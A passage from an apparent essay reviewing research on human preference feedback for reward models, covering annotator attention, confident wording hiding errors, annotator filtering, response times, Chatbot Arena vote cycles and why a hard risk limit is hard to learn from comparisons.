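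The first group also gave an overall score after looking for errors, and their scores correlated more strongly with almost every kind of error than the second group's. Hosking and colleagues conclude that checking for particular errors changes how people judge the whole text. That is plausible, but part of the difference would appear even if checking didn't change people's judgment, because someone who wrongly believes a text contains an error will both mark the error and lower her own overall score.

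The overall scores did convey one curve, rising with length up to a point and then falling. Students tended to lose this kind of relation when they passed it along a chain. But longer texts also contained more repetition, so a weighted sum with separate terms for length and repetition might produce much the same pattern.

### Confident wording hides errors

To test whether style affects what people notice, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to answer cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. The crowdworkers who marked errors were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked a sample of 300 answers themselves, about 60 for each of the five styles they tried. The table leaves out refusals.

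| Wording | Answers with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers | First figure as a share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The crowdworkers marked the fewest errors in the answers where the researchers found the most. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which may be why they contained fewer errors, but that can't explain why the crowdworkers marked more errors in them. The samples are small, and the researchers were not neutral judges of their own hypothesis. But the difference is large, and it is better evidence of a loss in judgment than the regression, because the crowdworkers were explicitly told to look for errors.

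This kind of loss can reverse an interaction between two features of an answer. Suppose the owner of the medical assistant wants an error to cost one point in a cautious answer and two points in an assertive one, because patients are more likely to act on confident advice. Her annotators deduct those amounts whenever they notice an error. If they notice 57% of the errors in cautious answers and 9% of those in assertive ones, the average deduction is 0.57 points for a cautious error and 0.18 for an assertive one. A reward model trained on these scores would learn to penalize errors less in assertive answers than in cautious ones.

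But the difficulty of judging interactions isn't the cause, because the feedback would also convey a simpler goal poorly. If the owner wanted one point deducted for every error, regardless of wording, the average deductions would be 0.57 and 0.09. The annotators needed more knowledge or more time to check the answers.

Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality at 0.68, though it is unclear which influenced the other. Llama 2, the only model in the experiment trained with full RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good. Hosking and colleagues treat this as only preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, because the models also differed in other ways.

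*What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025) describes an automatic method for finding which features of answers predict people's choices. The method showed that users of LMArena, a site where people vote between chatbots' answers, also tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Relabelling the harmful examples improved safety by 37% with no loss in general performance.

The relabelled data still consisted of comparisons between the same answers, so the original votes, rather than the form of the feedback, had prevented the safer result. Those votes were not necessarily errors of judgment, because someone who votes for a toxic answer may have wanted one. The data conveyed the voters' own objective, which differed from that of developers who wanted a safe model.

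### How annotators read

Annotators who miss errors may not have read everything. For *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the on-screen text so that people had to move the cursor over the words to read them. The researchers recruited 300 people online. For each of ten prompts, each person judged which of two answers was more helpful. Three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs.

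Annotators re-read some part of the text in 54% of trials. They re-read the answer they chose in 38.4%, the prompt in 26.1% and the answer they rejected in 25.4%. The paper's abstract calls returns to the prompt rare, which is a little strong for one trial in four. Of the annotators who re-read anything, 74% looked at their chosen answer last, probably to confirm their decision.

Suppose a patient mentions in passing that she takes blood thinners and then asks about painkillers. To apply the owner's limit on risk, an annotator has to check both answers against that detail. In about three-quarters of trials, annotators did not go back to the prompt, so they would have had to make any such check from memory. Looking at the chosen answer again may also be a poor way to catch a mistake if the answer breaks a condition given in the prompt.

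However, the study can't show that annotators forgot the instructions. The prompts averaged only 84 words, and most people can remember a short question while they read two answers. The pairs had no correct choice, so nobody knows whether annotators who re-read the prompt made fewer mistakes. Having to uncover blurred text may have discouraged re-reading. The study also excluded the longest tenth of the items, where re-reading would probably have helped most.

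Skipped endings may do more to limit what feedback can convey. Annotators rarely skipped words near the beginning of an answer but skipped more and more towards the end, especially in the answer they rejected. On average, they skipped about 22 words of the rejected answer and 16 of the chosen one. This can be a sensible way to save time, because half an answer is often enough to show that it is badly written or off the point.

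An annotator who reads only part of an answer can't confirm that it is safe, because one sentence with a dangerous dose anywhere in the text puts the answer over the limit. She can still estimate its clarity or tone reasonably well from half of it. Partial reading should therefore distort feedback about a limit more than feedback about a weighted sum of qualities spread evenly through the text. De Langis and colleagues did not test this, but an experimenter could by moving the same error from the first sentence of an answer to the last.

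The annotators agreed only modestly with the dataset's original labels, matching them 59% of the time when guessing would give 50%. The amount of text the annotators read was unrelated to whether they agreed with each other. But agreement would not reveal that people had skipped text, because two annotators who both skip the last paragraph will both miss a dose given there.

Annotators who agreed with each other were more likely to have re-read something, while those who disagreed more often went back and forth between the two answers. Re-reading may improve judgment, and going back and forth may suggest that the choice is close. It is hard to separate the effect of reading habits from how hard the two answers are to compare without randomly assigning people to re-read or not.

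### The reasons annotators write down

Annotators can also explain their choices. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents more than 40,000 comparisons by over 6,400 annotators, many of them specialists in science, programming or a particular language. The annotators justified each choice in 10 to 50 words. The researchers then searched the justifications for words associated with five qualities, counting "accurate" as a mention of correctness, for example, and "concise" as a mention of verbosity.

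Of the justifications, 49.4% mentioned correctness, 49.5% coherence, 31.2% verbosity, 16.5% general helpfulness and 9.2% complexity. These percentages add up to 156%, so the average justification mentioned about 1.6 of the five qualities.

It would be easy to conclude that annotators consider only one or two things at a time. But the same sum for each part of the dataset, and for the earlier HelpSteer2, suggests that the number depends heavily on how much people write:

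| Comparisons | Average length of justification | Qualities mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual | 144 characters | 1.2 |
| General | 228 characters | 1.6 |
| Science and technology | 223 characters | 1.8 |
| Code | 247 characters | 1.8 |
| HelpSteer2 (no limit of one or two sentences) | 483 characters | 2.4 |

The 50-word limit therefore causes some of the apparent narrowness, and that part of the loss comes from the form of the feedback. The word search also misses reasons that people phrase in unusual ways. The average of 1.6 doesn't show how much people vary, since nearly everyone could mention one or two qualities, or some could mention four and others none. People may also weigh a quality without mentioning it, or mention one that made no difference to their judgment.

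The instructions gave annotators another reason to keep their justifications brief. They ranked overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. Length and complexity were usually supposed to affect the choice only if the answers were otherwise tied. An annotator who follows this order can stop at the first quality on which the answers differ, and an honest justification would then mention only that quality.

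Almost a third of justifications mention verbosity, so some annotators may have given length more influence than the instructions allowed. But the search terms for verbosity include "detailed" and "thorough", which can also describe a complete answer, and completeness ranks high on the list. Looking at pairs in which the more accurate answer is also too long would better test whether people can apply these priorities, but Wang and colleagues do not report such a test.

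This attention to correctness contrasts with the low weight that Hosking and colleagues found annotators gave it. The more recent annotators had relevant expertise, explicit priorities and encouragement to check claims online. The studies differ in too many ways to say which of these helped, and annotators who mention correctness may still misjudge it. Still, specialists with clear instructions do not seem to ignore facts in favour of style.

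### Answers with no preference behind them

All of these analyses assume that the annotator has a preference to report, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that she sometimes doesn't. In survey research, the idea goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to the same political question often changed when they were asked again, as if many of them had no opinion and answered anyway.

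To apply this to chatbots, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted 44 cases in which someone had given the same answer very different ratings:

| Type of response | What lies behind the rating | Share of cases | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion, but the task demands an answer | 57% | Leave out or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment formed on the spot from whatever stands out | 32% | Improve the question and interpret with care |
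| Measurement artifact | Confusion or inattention | 9% | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real view, perhaps not yet settled | 2% | Use for training and allow for disagreement |

The very different ratings of a reply to "Hello" counted as non-attitudes, on the grounds that nobody could have a real preference about such a reply. The answer about Kanye West could seem either balanced or evasive, so its two ratings counted as a constructed preference. In an example of an artifact, the chatbot only repeated the user's message, and the same person rated this reply 47 one time and 1 another.

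The percentages are weak evidence of how common each type is, because the researchers chose only cases in which the ratings had changed. They also had to guess what people were thinking. For instance, they classified all 18 inconsistent ratings of greetings and other small talk as non-attitudes because they could not imagine a preference that would explain them. They would have classified a rating that changed because of a slip of the mouse the same way.

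The types still help show where an objective gets lost. An annotator with a non-attitude has no objective to convey, so neither a better interface nor a better learner would help. This matters less when annotators are applying an owner's written goal than when a developer wants to learn the annotators' own values. A constructed preference is a problem of judgment, because the annotator attends to one consideration the first time and another the next. An owner could prevent some of this by saying in advance whether she prefers neutral or direct answers.

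Wording can matter even when the meaning stays almost the same. Among the requests that people rated for harm, Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs that they considered equivalent, yet the two ratings in a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to one request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another. With so few pairs, an odd phrase in one could greatly affect the result.

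People may change their preferences because their beliefs about an agent's abilities have changed, so a changed preference is not always a sign of instability. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Someone who thinks the car drives perfectly should prefer the short road, while someone who expects mistakes should prefer the long one, although both want it to arrive quickly and safely. In the paper's experiment, changing what people believed about an agent's abilities significantly changed their preferences. Two annotators could disagree about a chatbot's risky answer because they have different beliefs about the chatbot's abilities.

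### Does filtering remove noise or people?

Ghafouri and colleagues removed annotators they judged inconsistent, which seems sensible if those annotators answer without a stable preference. Removing them flipped 18.6% of the majority verdicts on harm, but whether that is an improvement depends on how inconsistency was measured.

They did not use repeated ratings for this, because nobody had rated the same request twice. Instead, they grouped the requests into themes such as self-harm or privacy and calculated for each annotator:

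inconsistency = variance of her ratings within a theme / average variance of random sets of her ratings

A value near 1 means that an annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across unrelated requests. But requests on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Suppose one annotator rates five requests about self-harm, two for methods and three for advice on supporting a friend. She gives the first two 90 and the others 10, for a variance of 1,536. A second annotator considers the whole subject off limits and gives all five 90, so her variance is zero. If random sets of each person's ratings have an average variance of 1,000, the first annotator's inconsistency is about 1.5 and the second's is 0.

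The first annotator is following a clear rule, but the filter would remove her before it removed the second. A sharp limit produces this pattern because ratings jump from low to high when a request crosses it. Filtering on this measure could therefore discard the people who convey a limit most clearly.

It would also explain why the more consistent half of annotators rated requests as more harmful. Someone who rates every request on a sensitive theme as harmful will give high ratings that vary little. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the correlation between inconsistency and lenient ratings (−0.65) as evidence that inconsistency biases the results. The correlation could equally mean that their measure counts a certain kind of leniency as inconsistency.

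The 18.6% figure seems to combine two comparisons. The researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took the majority verdict, counting ratings above 50 as harmful. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half flipped 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. Together that makes 28 flips, in a dataset of 150 requests. If the figure is this total, removing the less consistent half changed about 11% of verdicts. Removing a random half of the annotators would probably flip some too, especially for requests with ratings close to 50, but the paper doesn't test this.

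Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency, so the filter probably does not remove any one social group, though it can still remove a point of view. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model.

Some disagreement clearly reflects stable differences between people. *What's In My Human Feedback?* reports that, in one dataset, learning how much each annotator cared about various subjective features improved predictions of people's choices. It would not have helped if the differences between annotators had been pure noise.

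Filtering by agreement carries a similar risk. HelpSteer3 collected three to five judgments of each pair of answers and kept the three that agreed best. Suppose four annotators slightly prefer an answer that reads well, while the fifth notices that it recommends a dangerous dose and marks the other answer as much better. The filter removes the judgment of the only annotator who saw the problem. It also guarantees fairly high agreement among the remaining judgments, so their agreement is weak evidence of their quality.

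A fairer way to detect noise is to show annotators some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each annotator's items, and in their example 500 repeats add $250 to a $5,000 project. This would catch someone who answers at random without penalising anyone for being lenient or for drawing fine distinctions. But an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the owner means "informative" would go undetected, because her answers would be consistent even though they convey a different objective.

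### Separate ratings for each quality

One overall score leaves out a lot, so developers could ask for a separate rating of each quality. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on about 5,000 computer-generated images. Each image's overall score was the average of ratings from nine people. One reward model learned to predict this score directly. Others predicted up to twelve attributes, such as whether the image was distorted or showed the right objects, and then combined these predictions in a weighted sum.

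The model trained only on overall scores predicted people's ratings of new images better than the models that used attributes did. But when people compared images selected by each type of model, they showed no clear preference. They chose the overall model's image 25.6% of the time and the attribute model's image 24.9% of the time, and were unsure 49.5% of the time.

One possible explanation is that the twelve attributes were not the ones people cared about. In a second experiment, Collins and colleagues therefore defined the objective themselves. They used simple rules to label each image good or bad, checking whether it was photorealistic, then whether it was visually compelling, then whether it was chaotic. This time, a model that learned about those three attributes did better than one trained only on the final labels. Adding other attributes helped little, and a model that had only irrelevant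 attributes did much worse.

A model trained on ratings of separate attributes can learn from annotators only what those ratings convey. If annotators rate medical answers for clarity, tone and detail, no weighting of those ratings can recover a concern about dangerous doses unless risk correlates with one of them. An overall score lets an annotator mark an answer down for a reason the developer didn't anticipate. Separate ratings are therefore most useful to an owner who already knows what matters to her.

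Another AI model supplied the attribute scores, so the experiments do not show how well people can provide such ratings. Any advantage or disadvantage came from the form of the feedback and the learner. Human annotators only compared the selected images, first overall and then on each of eight attributes. The overall comparison took 53 seconds on average. Seven of the attributes took between 13 and 24 seconds each, but judging which image was more distorted took 56. All eight together took about three and a half times as long as the overall comparison, so a developer with a fixed budget could get far fewer images judged this way.

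Judging one quality is therefore usually quicker than judging everything, as the hypothesis predicts. But people were often unsure about single attributes too. In 98.6% of cases, they could not say which of two images was funnier, presumably because neither was funny.

Ratings of different qualities may not be independent either. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a text that the same model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers rightly marked these texts as irrelevant, but they also marked them more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Once people had decided that an answer was bad, they apparently saw other faults in it too.

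An annotator who is impressed by a well-written medical answer could likewise underrate its risk. Asking her for five separate ratings would then record the same impression five times. Having a different person rate each quality might help, since a pharmacist who only checks the dose has less reason to form an opinion about the style.

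## Votes between chatbots and the cost of limited attention

An annotator who overlooks a dangerous dose can cast the same vote as one who notices it and doesn't mind. A Bradley–Terry learner treats both votes as evidence that the dose matters little. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proposes a model that keeps the two cases apart:

log odds of choosing A over B = default + attention × (value of A − value of B)

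The log odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of choosing A to the chance of choosing B. In the Bradley–Terry model, they equal the difference between the two answers' scores. An answer's value is what the annotator would think it worth after considering everything relevant to the owner's goal. Attention is a number, zero or higher, that measures how strongly a true difference in value affects her choice. The default is anything that pushes her towards one answer regardless of value, such as its position on the screen. If there is no default and attention is 1 in every comparison, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model.

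The idea comes from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people keep checking only while it seems worth the effort. In this theory, attention is one divided by the cost of information. Xing uses the theory to motivate the formula, but the formula follows exactly from the theory only under special conditions.

Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 2. If the difference is obvious and attention is 1, 88% of annotators choose A. If the difference lies in one line of a dosage table, attention might be only 0.1. The log odds are then 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, and 55% choose A. But 55% would also choose A if it were only 0.2 better and everyone had read both answers carefully. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes would give the two answers almost equal scores in both cases.

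Low attention, like skipped endings, is probably a bigger problem for feedback about risk than for feedback about tone. But it would spoil feedback about both a simple penalty on risk and a limit on risk, so low attention alone does not support the hypothesis that limits are especially hard to communicate.

### How correct majorities produce a wrong ranking

If annotators' attention is equally low in every comparison, all the learned scores shrink by the same factor and the ranking stays correct. If annotators favour answers with headings by a fixed amount, one score per answer still fits the votes, but the scores include a bonus for headings. If attention differs from pair to pair, there may be no set of scores that fits the votes.

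Xing shows this with three items whose true values are 2, 1 and 0. They could be three answers about a painkiller. Answer A gives the right dose and every warning, B leaves out a warning, and C gives the wrong dose. B and C are otherwise almost identical, so annotators easily see how they differ. A is much longer and has a different layout, so comparing it with either of the others takes more work. Xing writes the log odds as multiples of a small number ε, which is 0.1 here:

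| Comparison | True difference | Attention | Log odds | Votes for the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| A with C | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 52.5% |
| B with C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 62.2% |

The majority is right in every comparison, but the sizes of the leads are inconsistent. If A leads B by 0.1 and B leads C by 0.5, A should lead C by 0.6, but the votes imply a lead of only 0.1. The fitted Bradley–Terry scores therefore can't match all three leads.

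Let C's score be 0, A's score x and B's score y. When annotators compare all pairs equally often, the best fit predicts the right total number of wins for each answer. For small log odds, this is nearly the same as getting each answer's total log odds right:

For A: (x − y) + x = 0.1 + 0.1, so 2x − y = 0.2

For B: (y − x) + y = −0.1 + 0.5, so 2y − x = 0.4

The first equation gives y = 2x − 0.2. Substituting this into the second gives 3x = 0.8, so x is 0.267 and y is 0.333. In Xing's notation, A scores 8/3 × ε and B scores 10/3 × ε. The fit ranks B above A, although A is the best answer and wins both of its comparisons.

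B wrongly ranks above A because it wins more votes in total. With 1,000 votes on each pair, A gets 525 against B and 525 against C, for a total of 1,050. B gets 475 against A and 622 against C, for a total of 1,097. Voters easily spot C's wrong dose when they compare it with B, so B gets more votes against C than A does. According to Xing, the order is still wrong when ε is 0.4 and the calculation uses no approximation.

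The result also depends on how often the developer chooses each pair, because of the averaging over pairs that Pukdee and colleagues describe. If annotators compared A with B three times as often as each of the other pairs, A would score about 0.314 and B about 0.286, so the same people with the same attention would produce the right ranking.

The annotators barely noticed A's advantages, so their judgments lost information. But the learner caused the reversal. A method that recorded only which answer won the majority in each comparison would have ranked all three correctly, given enough votes to establish a lead of 52.5% to 47.5%.

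### What the votes cannot separate

More votes would not reveal why people chose A 55% of the time. Each of these explanations gives log odds of 0.2:

| Explanation | Default | Attention | Value of A − value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answers are almost equally good | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| A is much better, but few people notice | 0 | 0.1 | 2 |
| B is much better, but A looks more trustworthy | 0.4 | 0.1 | −2 |

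Xing proves that for any values and any levels of attention a researcher might assume, some set of defaults makes the formula match the votes exactly. A larger reward model or a million more votes would measure the 55% more precisely without making any of the explanations less likely. If a researcher can rule out defaults, the majority in each pair shows which answer is better, though not by how much.

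Even then, low attention is expensive. Suppose one of two answers is better by δ, and a researcher who knows the level of attention β wants to find out which. If the chance of a wrong conclusion may be at most α, Xing proves that the number of votes n must satisfy:

n ≥ 4(1 − 2α)² / (β²δ²)

Halving attention therefore quadruples the minimum number of votes. The table uses a difference of 2 and a 5% chance of error. The last column estimates how many votes a researcher would need if she went with the majority.

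| Attention | Votes for the better answer | Minimum for any method | Needed for a simple majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 21 | about 67 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 81 | about 270 |
| 0.05 | 52.5% | 324 | about 1,080 |

This undermines a common way of choosing which answers to compare. In the Bradley–Terry model, a vote is most informative about the difference between two answers when people split evenly, so a developer might collect extra votes on such pairs. In Xing's model, the information in a vote is also multiplied by the square of attention. When the split is close to even, one vote at an attention of 0.5 gives about as much information as 100 votes at 0.05. If attention is zero, the votes are coin flips and contain no information about value.

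A developer could learn more by changing how closely annotators pay attention than by collecting more votes. For example, she could highlight the doses for a random half of the annotators. If 80% of them chose A, compared with 55% of the others, that would suggest the answers differed in a way most people had missed. The test is imperfect because highlighting the doses also hints that annotators should base their choice on them. Showing each pair in both orders cancels out default preferences based on position, but not a default preference for confident wording.

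### Cycles in Chatbot Arena

Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site later renamed LMArena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models picked by the site, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

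Xing started with 57,477 votes, dropped the ties, and kept pairs of models with at least 100 remaining votes, which left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 models. Xing then split the log odds for these pairs into a part that can be produced by giving each model one score and a remainder that no set of scores can produce. The cyclic share is the remainder's sum of squares divided by the total sum of squares. In the painkiller example, the fit misses each of the three log odds by 0.167, and the cyclic share is 31%.

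The cyclic share in the Arena votes was 4.2%. Some cycles appear by chance whenever the number of votes is limited, so Xing simulated the votes 2,000 times from the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in the simulations and was rarely as high as in the real votes (p = 0.008). One score per model therefore cannot fully explain how people voted.

The misfit is small, however. Using single scores loses about 0.0034 bits per vote, or about 0.0013 after a rough correction for noise. The result also weakens when ties count as half a win for each side (p = 0.06), and it is no longer significant if the analysis then includes pairs with fewer votes.

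Cycles can also arise when every voter pays full attention, because the votes pool many people and prompts. Suppose a third of voters rank three models X, Y, Z, a third rank them Y, Z, X, and a third rank them Z, X, Y. Each voter is consistent, yet X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each by two to one. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) traces this observation to Ramon Llull's thirteenth-century writings on church elections, and suggests that it may explain cycles in language models' own choices. Xing acknowledges that pooling could have caused the Arena cycles too.

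### Near-copies and ties

In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) examined a much larger set of 1.8 million Arena votes and found that single scores fit badly for votes between similar models. Votes between two versions of the same model were more one-sided than their scores implied, with log odds 1.37 times as large. For two sizes of the same model, the factor was 1.26. For example, the larger version of Llama 3 beat the smaller one in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%.

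Bakshi and colleagues point out that limited attention predicts less decisive votes when two models are hard to tell apart, whereas votes between these near-copies were more decisive. But near-copies may be easy to tell apart side by side, because the reader can ignore everything they share. That is why B and C were the easy pair in the painkiller example. Xing's model can accommodate either result by assuming high or low attention, so neither result tests it without a separate measurement of attention.

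Another possible explanation for the near-copies is that voters differ in how much they like features that related models share. Arena votes cannot be used to separate this from the effect of similarity between the answers.

Correcting for the effect hardly changed the leaderboard, and no two related models swapped places. The ranking reversal in Xing's example is therefore possible in theory, but this correction revealed no sign of it on Arena. Reward models might be more vulnerable, since developers often train them on pairs of answers from the same model. They also score single answers instead of a model's average performance, so the Arena result may not apply to them. In human comparisons of summaries, Bakshi and colleagues found a smaller effect (a factor of 1.17) for summaries by the same model, but it did not hold up in the training portion of the data alone.

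Ties may reflect easy or objective prompts more than differences that people failed to see. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a language model score the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 Arena prompts from 0 to 5. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest prompts and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. The gap between the two competing models' skill ratings had little effect on the chance of a tie.

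A tie on an easy question probably means that both models got it right, so the voter missed nothing. If voters often declared ties because they couldn't judge the answers to hard questions, hard prompts should also have produced extra ties, but there was no significant increase. Voters who can't judge the answers may instead pick the one that looks better, in which case their votes are among the decisive ones.

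### Response time and the size of a difference

Xing also looked for information outside the votes, in an experiment where the true differences were known. Tavares, Perona and Rangel (2017), in *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making*, showed 25 people a line at a target angle, then asked them which of two other lines was closer to that angle. The participants had no time limit, and a camera tracked their eyes. Each person made 1,344 such choices over four days. The two lines' distances from the target angle differed by 0, 5, 10 or 15 degrees.

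Xing analysed 31,854 of these choices. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which line was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. The time people took to choose carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the lines were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

Although 0.035 bits is 350 times 0.0001 bits, it is still very little. Given how often each size of difference appeared in the design, the uncertainty about the size was about 1.75 bits, so one response time resolved about 2% of it. Measuring a difference with any precision would take many response times.

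People also varied greatly in how well they told the lines apart. One step of difference raised the log odds of picking the closer line by 0.45 for the least sensitive participant, who would pick it 61% of the time, and by 2.70 for the most sensitive, who would pick it 94% of the time. Xing treats this as direct evidence that attention varies between people, but differences in eyesight would have the same effect, and the model does not distinguish the two.

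### Would response times help with annotation?

The usual model of response times is the diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until she has enough for one side. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes that a version of it reduces to the Bradley–Terry model if we ignore the times. If v is the strength of the evidence and b is how much evidence she requires before deciding, then:

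P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2bv))

average time = (b / v) × tanh(bv)

We can use these formulas to check whether response time would have revealed why 55% of annotators chose A. The units of time in the table are arbitrary.

| Situation | Strength of evidence (v) | Evidence required (b) | Votes for A | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal answers, careful annotators | 0.1 | 1 | 55% | 1.00 |
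| Large difference, hasty annotators | 1 | 0.1 | 55% | 0.01 |
| Large difference, careful annotators who don't know the subject | 0.1 | 1 | 55% | 1.00 |

Response time identifies hasty annotators but not careful ones who know no pharmacology, because a large difference that they cannot recognise gives them the same weak evidence as a small one. Xing argues that response times contain the information needed to distinguish close answers from hidden differences. But the experiment with lines couldn't show this, because its large differences were all easy to see.

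Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use response times for a different purpose, to estimate the average preference of people who disagree. Suppose nine annotators mildly prefer answer A, while a tenth sees a danger in it and strongly prefers B. A gets most of the votes, even if B has the higher average value across the ten. If strong preferences produce fast decisions, the tenth vote can be given more weight because it was fast. They prove that their method recovers the average preference from anonymous votes, even if each person votes only once. The method worked on simulated data and on choices between rewards received at different times.

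Their proof assumes that everyone requires the same amount of evidence, so it doesn't cover a mix of careful and hasty annotators. Reading also differs from looking at two lines, where all the evidence is visible at once. The annotator who finds a dangerous dose may well be the slowest of the ten, because she was the only one who checked it. A method that gives fast votes more weight would then count hers for less.

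One test on real annotations was discouraging. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, trained reward models on MultiPref, a set of about 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers with four judgments of each. Their method encourages larger score gaps for comparisons where the preference seems stronger. When they used response time as the sign of strength, they compared times only within the same annotator and between texts of similar length. They then scored the reward models on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2:

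| Sign of a strong preference | Score |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary Bradley–Terry) | 52.6 |
| Fast response | 47.2 |
| Random numbers | 47.7 |
| Annotator called the preference "clear", not "slight" | 53.2 |
| Agreement among the four annotators | 55.6 |

Response time was no better than random numbers. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that this is because the timer also covered other work, including rating separate qualities and writing justifications. A timer that stopped at the choice might do better, so the result doesn't rule out response time as a signal. Agreement helped, but measuring it took all four judgments per pair, while the ordinary model learned from one.

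### Where people look

Eye movements might show more directly what someone has missed. In the experiment with lines, looking at one line for a second longer than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log odds of choosing it, almost as much as one step of real difference. People may look longer at a line because they already favour it, much as annotators tend to re-read the answer they choose. But in a second experiment, Tavares and colleagues steered people's gaze towards a randomly selected line, which shifted their choices towards that line. This suggests that part of the association exists because looking influences choice.

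There is still little evidence for chatbot answers. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, tracked the eyes of 24 people and found differences between how they read the answers they preferred and how they read the others. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, trained a reward model with a representation of where readers look. The model predicted preferences more accurately than their baseline.

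However, a model can predict votes more accurately without learning what annotators would choose if they had noticed everything. If people favour whatever they look at longest, a model that uses gaze could predict their votes better by learning this tendency. Gaze would be more useful for checking whether an annotator ever looked at the dose. If she did not, her vote does not show how much risk she would accept.

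## Teaching a limit that must not be crossed

An annotator who reads every line and never makes a mistake can still fail to convey a limit, because few comparisons depend on it. We can work out how few by giving each of the medical assistant's answers a helpfulness h and a risk r, both between 0 and 1. The owner rejects any answer with a risk above 0.9. When two answers are on the same side of this limit, she prefers the more helpful one.

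### Why no weight on risk works

A learner built on weighted sums scores each answer as h − wr and looks for the right weight w. Two of the owner's choices are enough to defeat it:

| She prefers | To | What the weight must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| h = 0.1, r = 0.85 | h = 1, r = 0.95 | 0.1 − 0.85w > 1 − 0.95w, so w > 9 |
| h = 0.9, r = 0.5 | h = 0.1, r = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.5w > 0.1 − 0.4w, so w < 8 |

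A weight above 9 keeps the assistant from crossing the limit in the first pair, but in the second pair it makes the assistant give up almost all its helpfulness to lower a risk the owner already accepts.

She chose correctly both times and the comparisons recorded her choices, so the loss is in the learner. A neural network can represent a sudden drop at 0.9, but to learn it, the network needs evidence of where the drop is.

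### How few comparisons depend on the limit

Suppose a developer picks pairs of answers at random, with h and r independent and spread evenly from 0 to 1. In 18% of pairs, one answer is acceptable and the other isn't (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). In half of those, the acceptable answer is also more helpful. A learner that ignored risk would therefore predict 91% of the owner's choices.

Now suppose the learner knows there is a limit and has to find out whether it is 0.90 or 0.91. A comparison can help only if exactly one of its two answers has a risk between these values, which happens with probability 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or 0.0198. One of the possible limits then separates the answers and the other doesn't. The owner picks the acceptable answer if her limit separates them, and the more helpful one otherwise. These choices differ half the time, so a random comparison distinguishes the two limits with probability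 0.0099, or about 1 in 100. The developer needs about 300 comparisons for a 95% chance of getting at least one that distinguishes them.

Real answers are probably less evenly spread. If one answer in 1,000 has a risk between 0.90 and 0.91, only about one comparison in 1,000 helps.

Weights are almost as hard to determine as limits. If the owner's objective were h − wr, about 1.6 random comparisons in 100 would distinguish a weight of 1 from a weight of 1.1. But she loses little from a small mistake about a weight, because it matters only for pairs she finds almost equally good, whereas a small mistake about a limit can lead the assistant to give answers she would reject outright.

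### Finding the limit in seven questions

The developer could instead show the owner single answers and ask whether each is acceptable. With randomly chosen answers, this is no more efficient per question than comparisons, since again about 1 in 100 falls between 0.90 and 0.91. The gain comes from choosing the answers. As *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) explains, a learner that asks about the middle of the remaining range halves it with every question:

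| Question | Risk of the answer | Acceptable? | The limit is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Yes | 0.5 and 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | Yes | 0.75 and 1 |
| 3 | 0.875 | Yes | 0.875 and 1 |
| 4 | 0.9375 | No | 0.875 and 0.9375 |
| 5 | 0.9063 | No | 0.875 and 0.9063 |
| 6 | 0.8906 | Yes | 0.8906 and 0.9063 |
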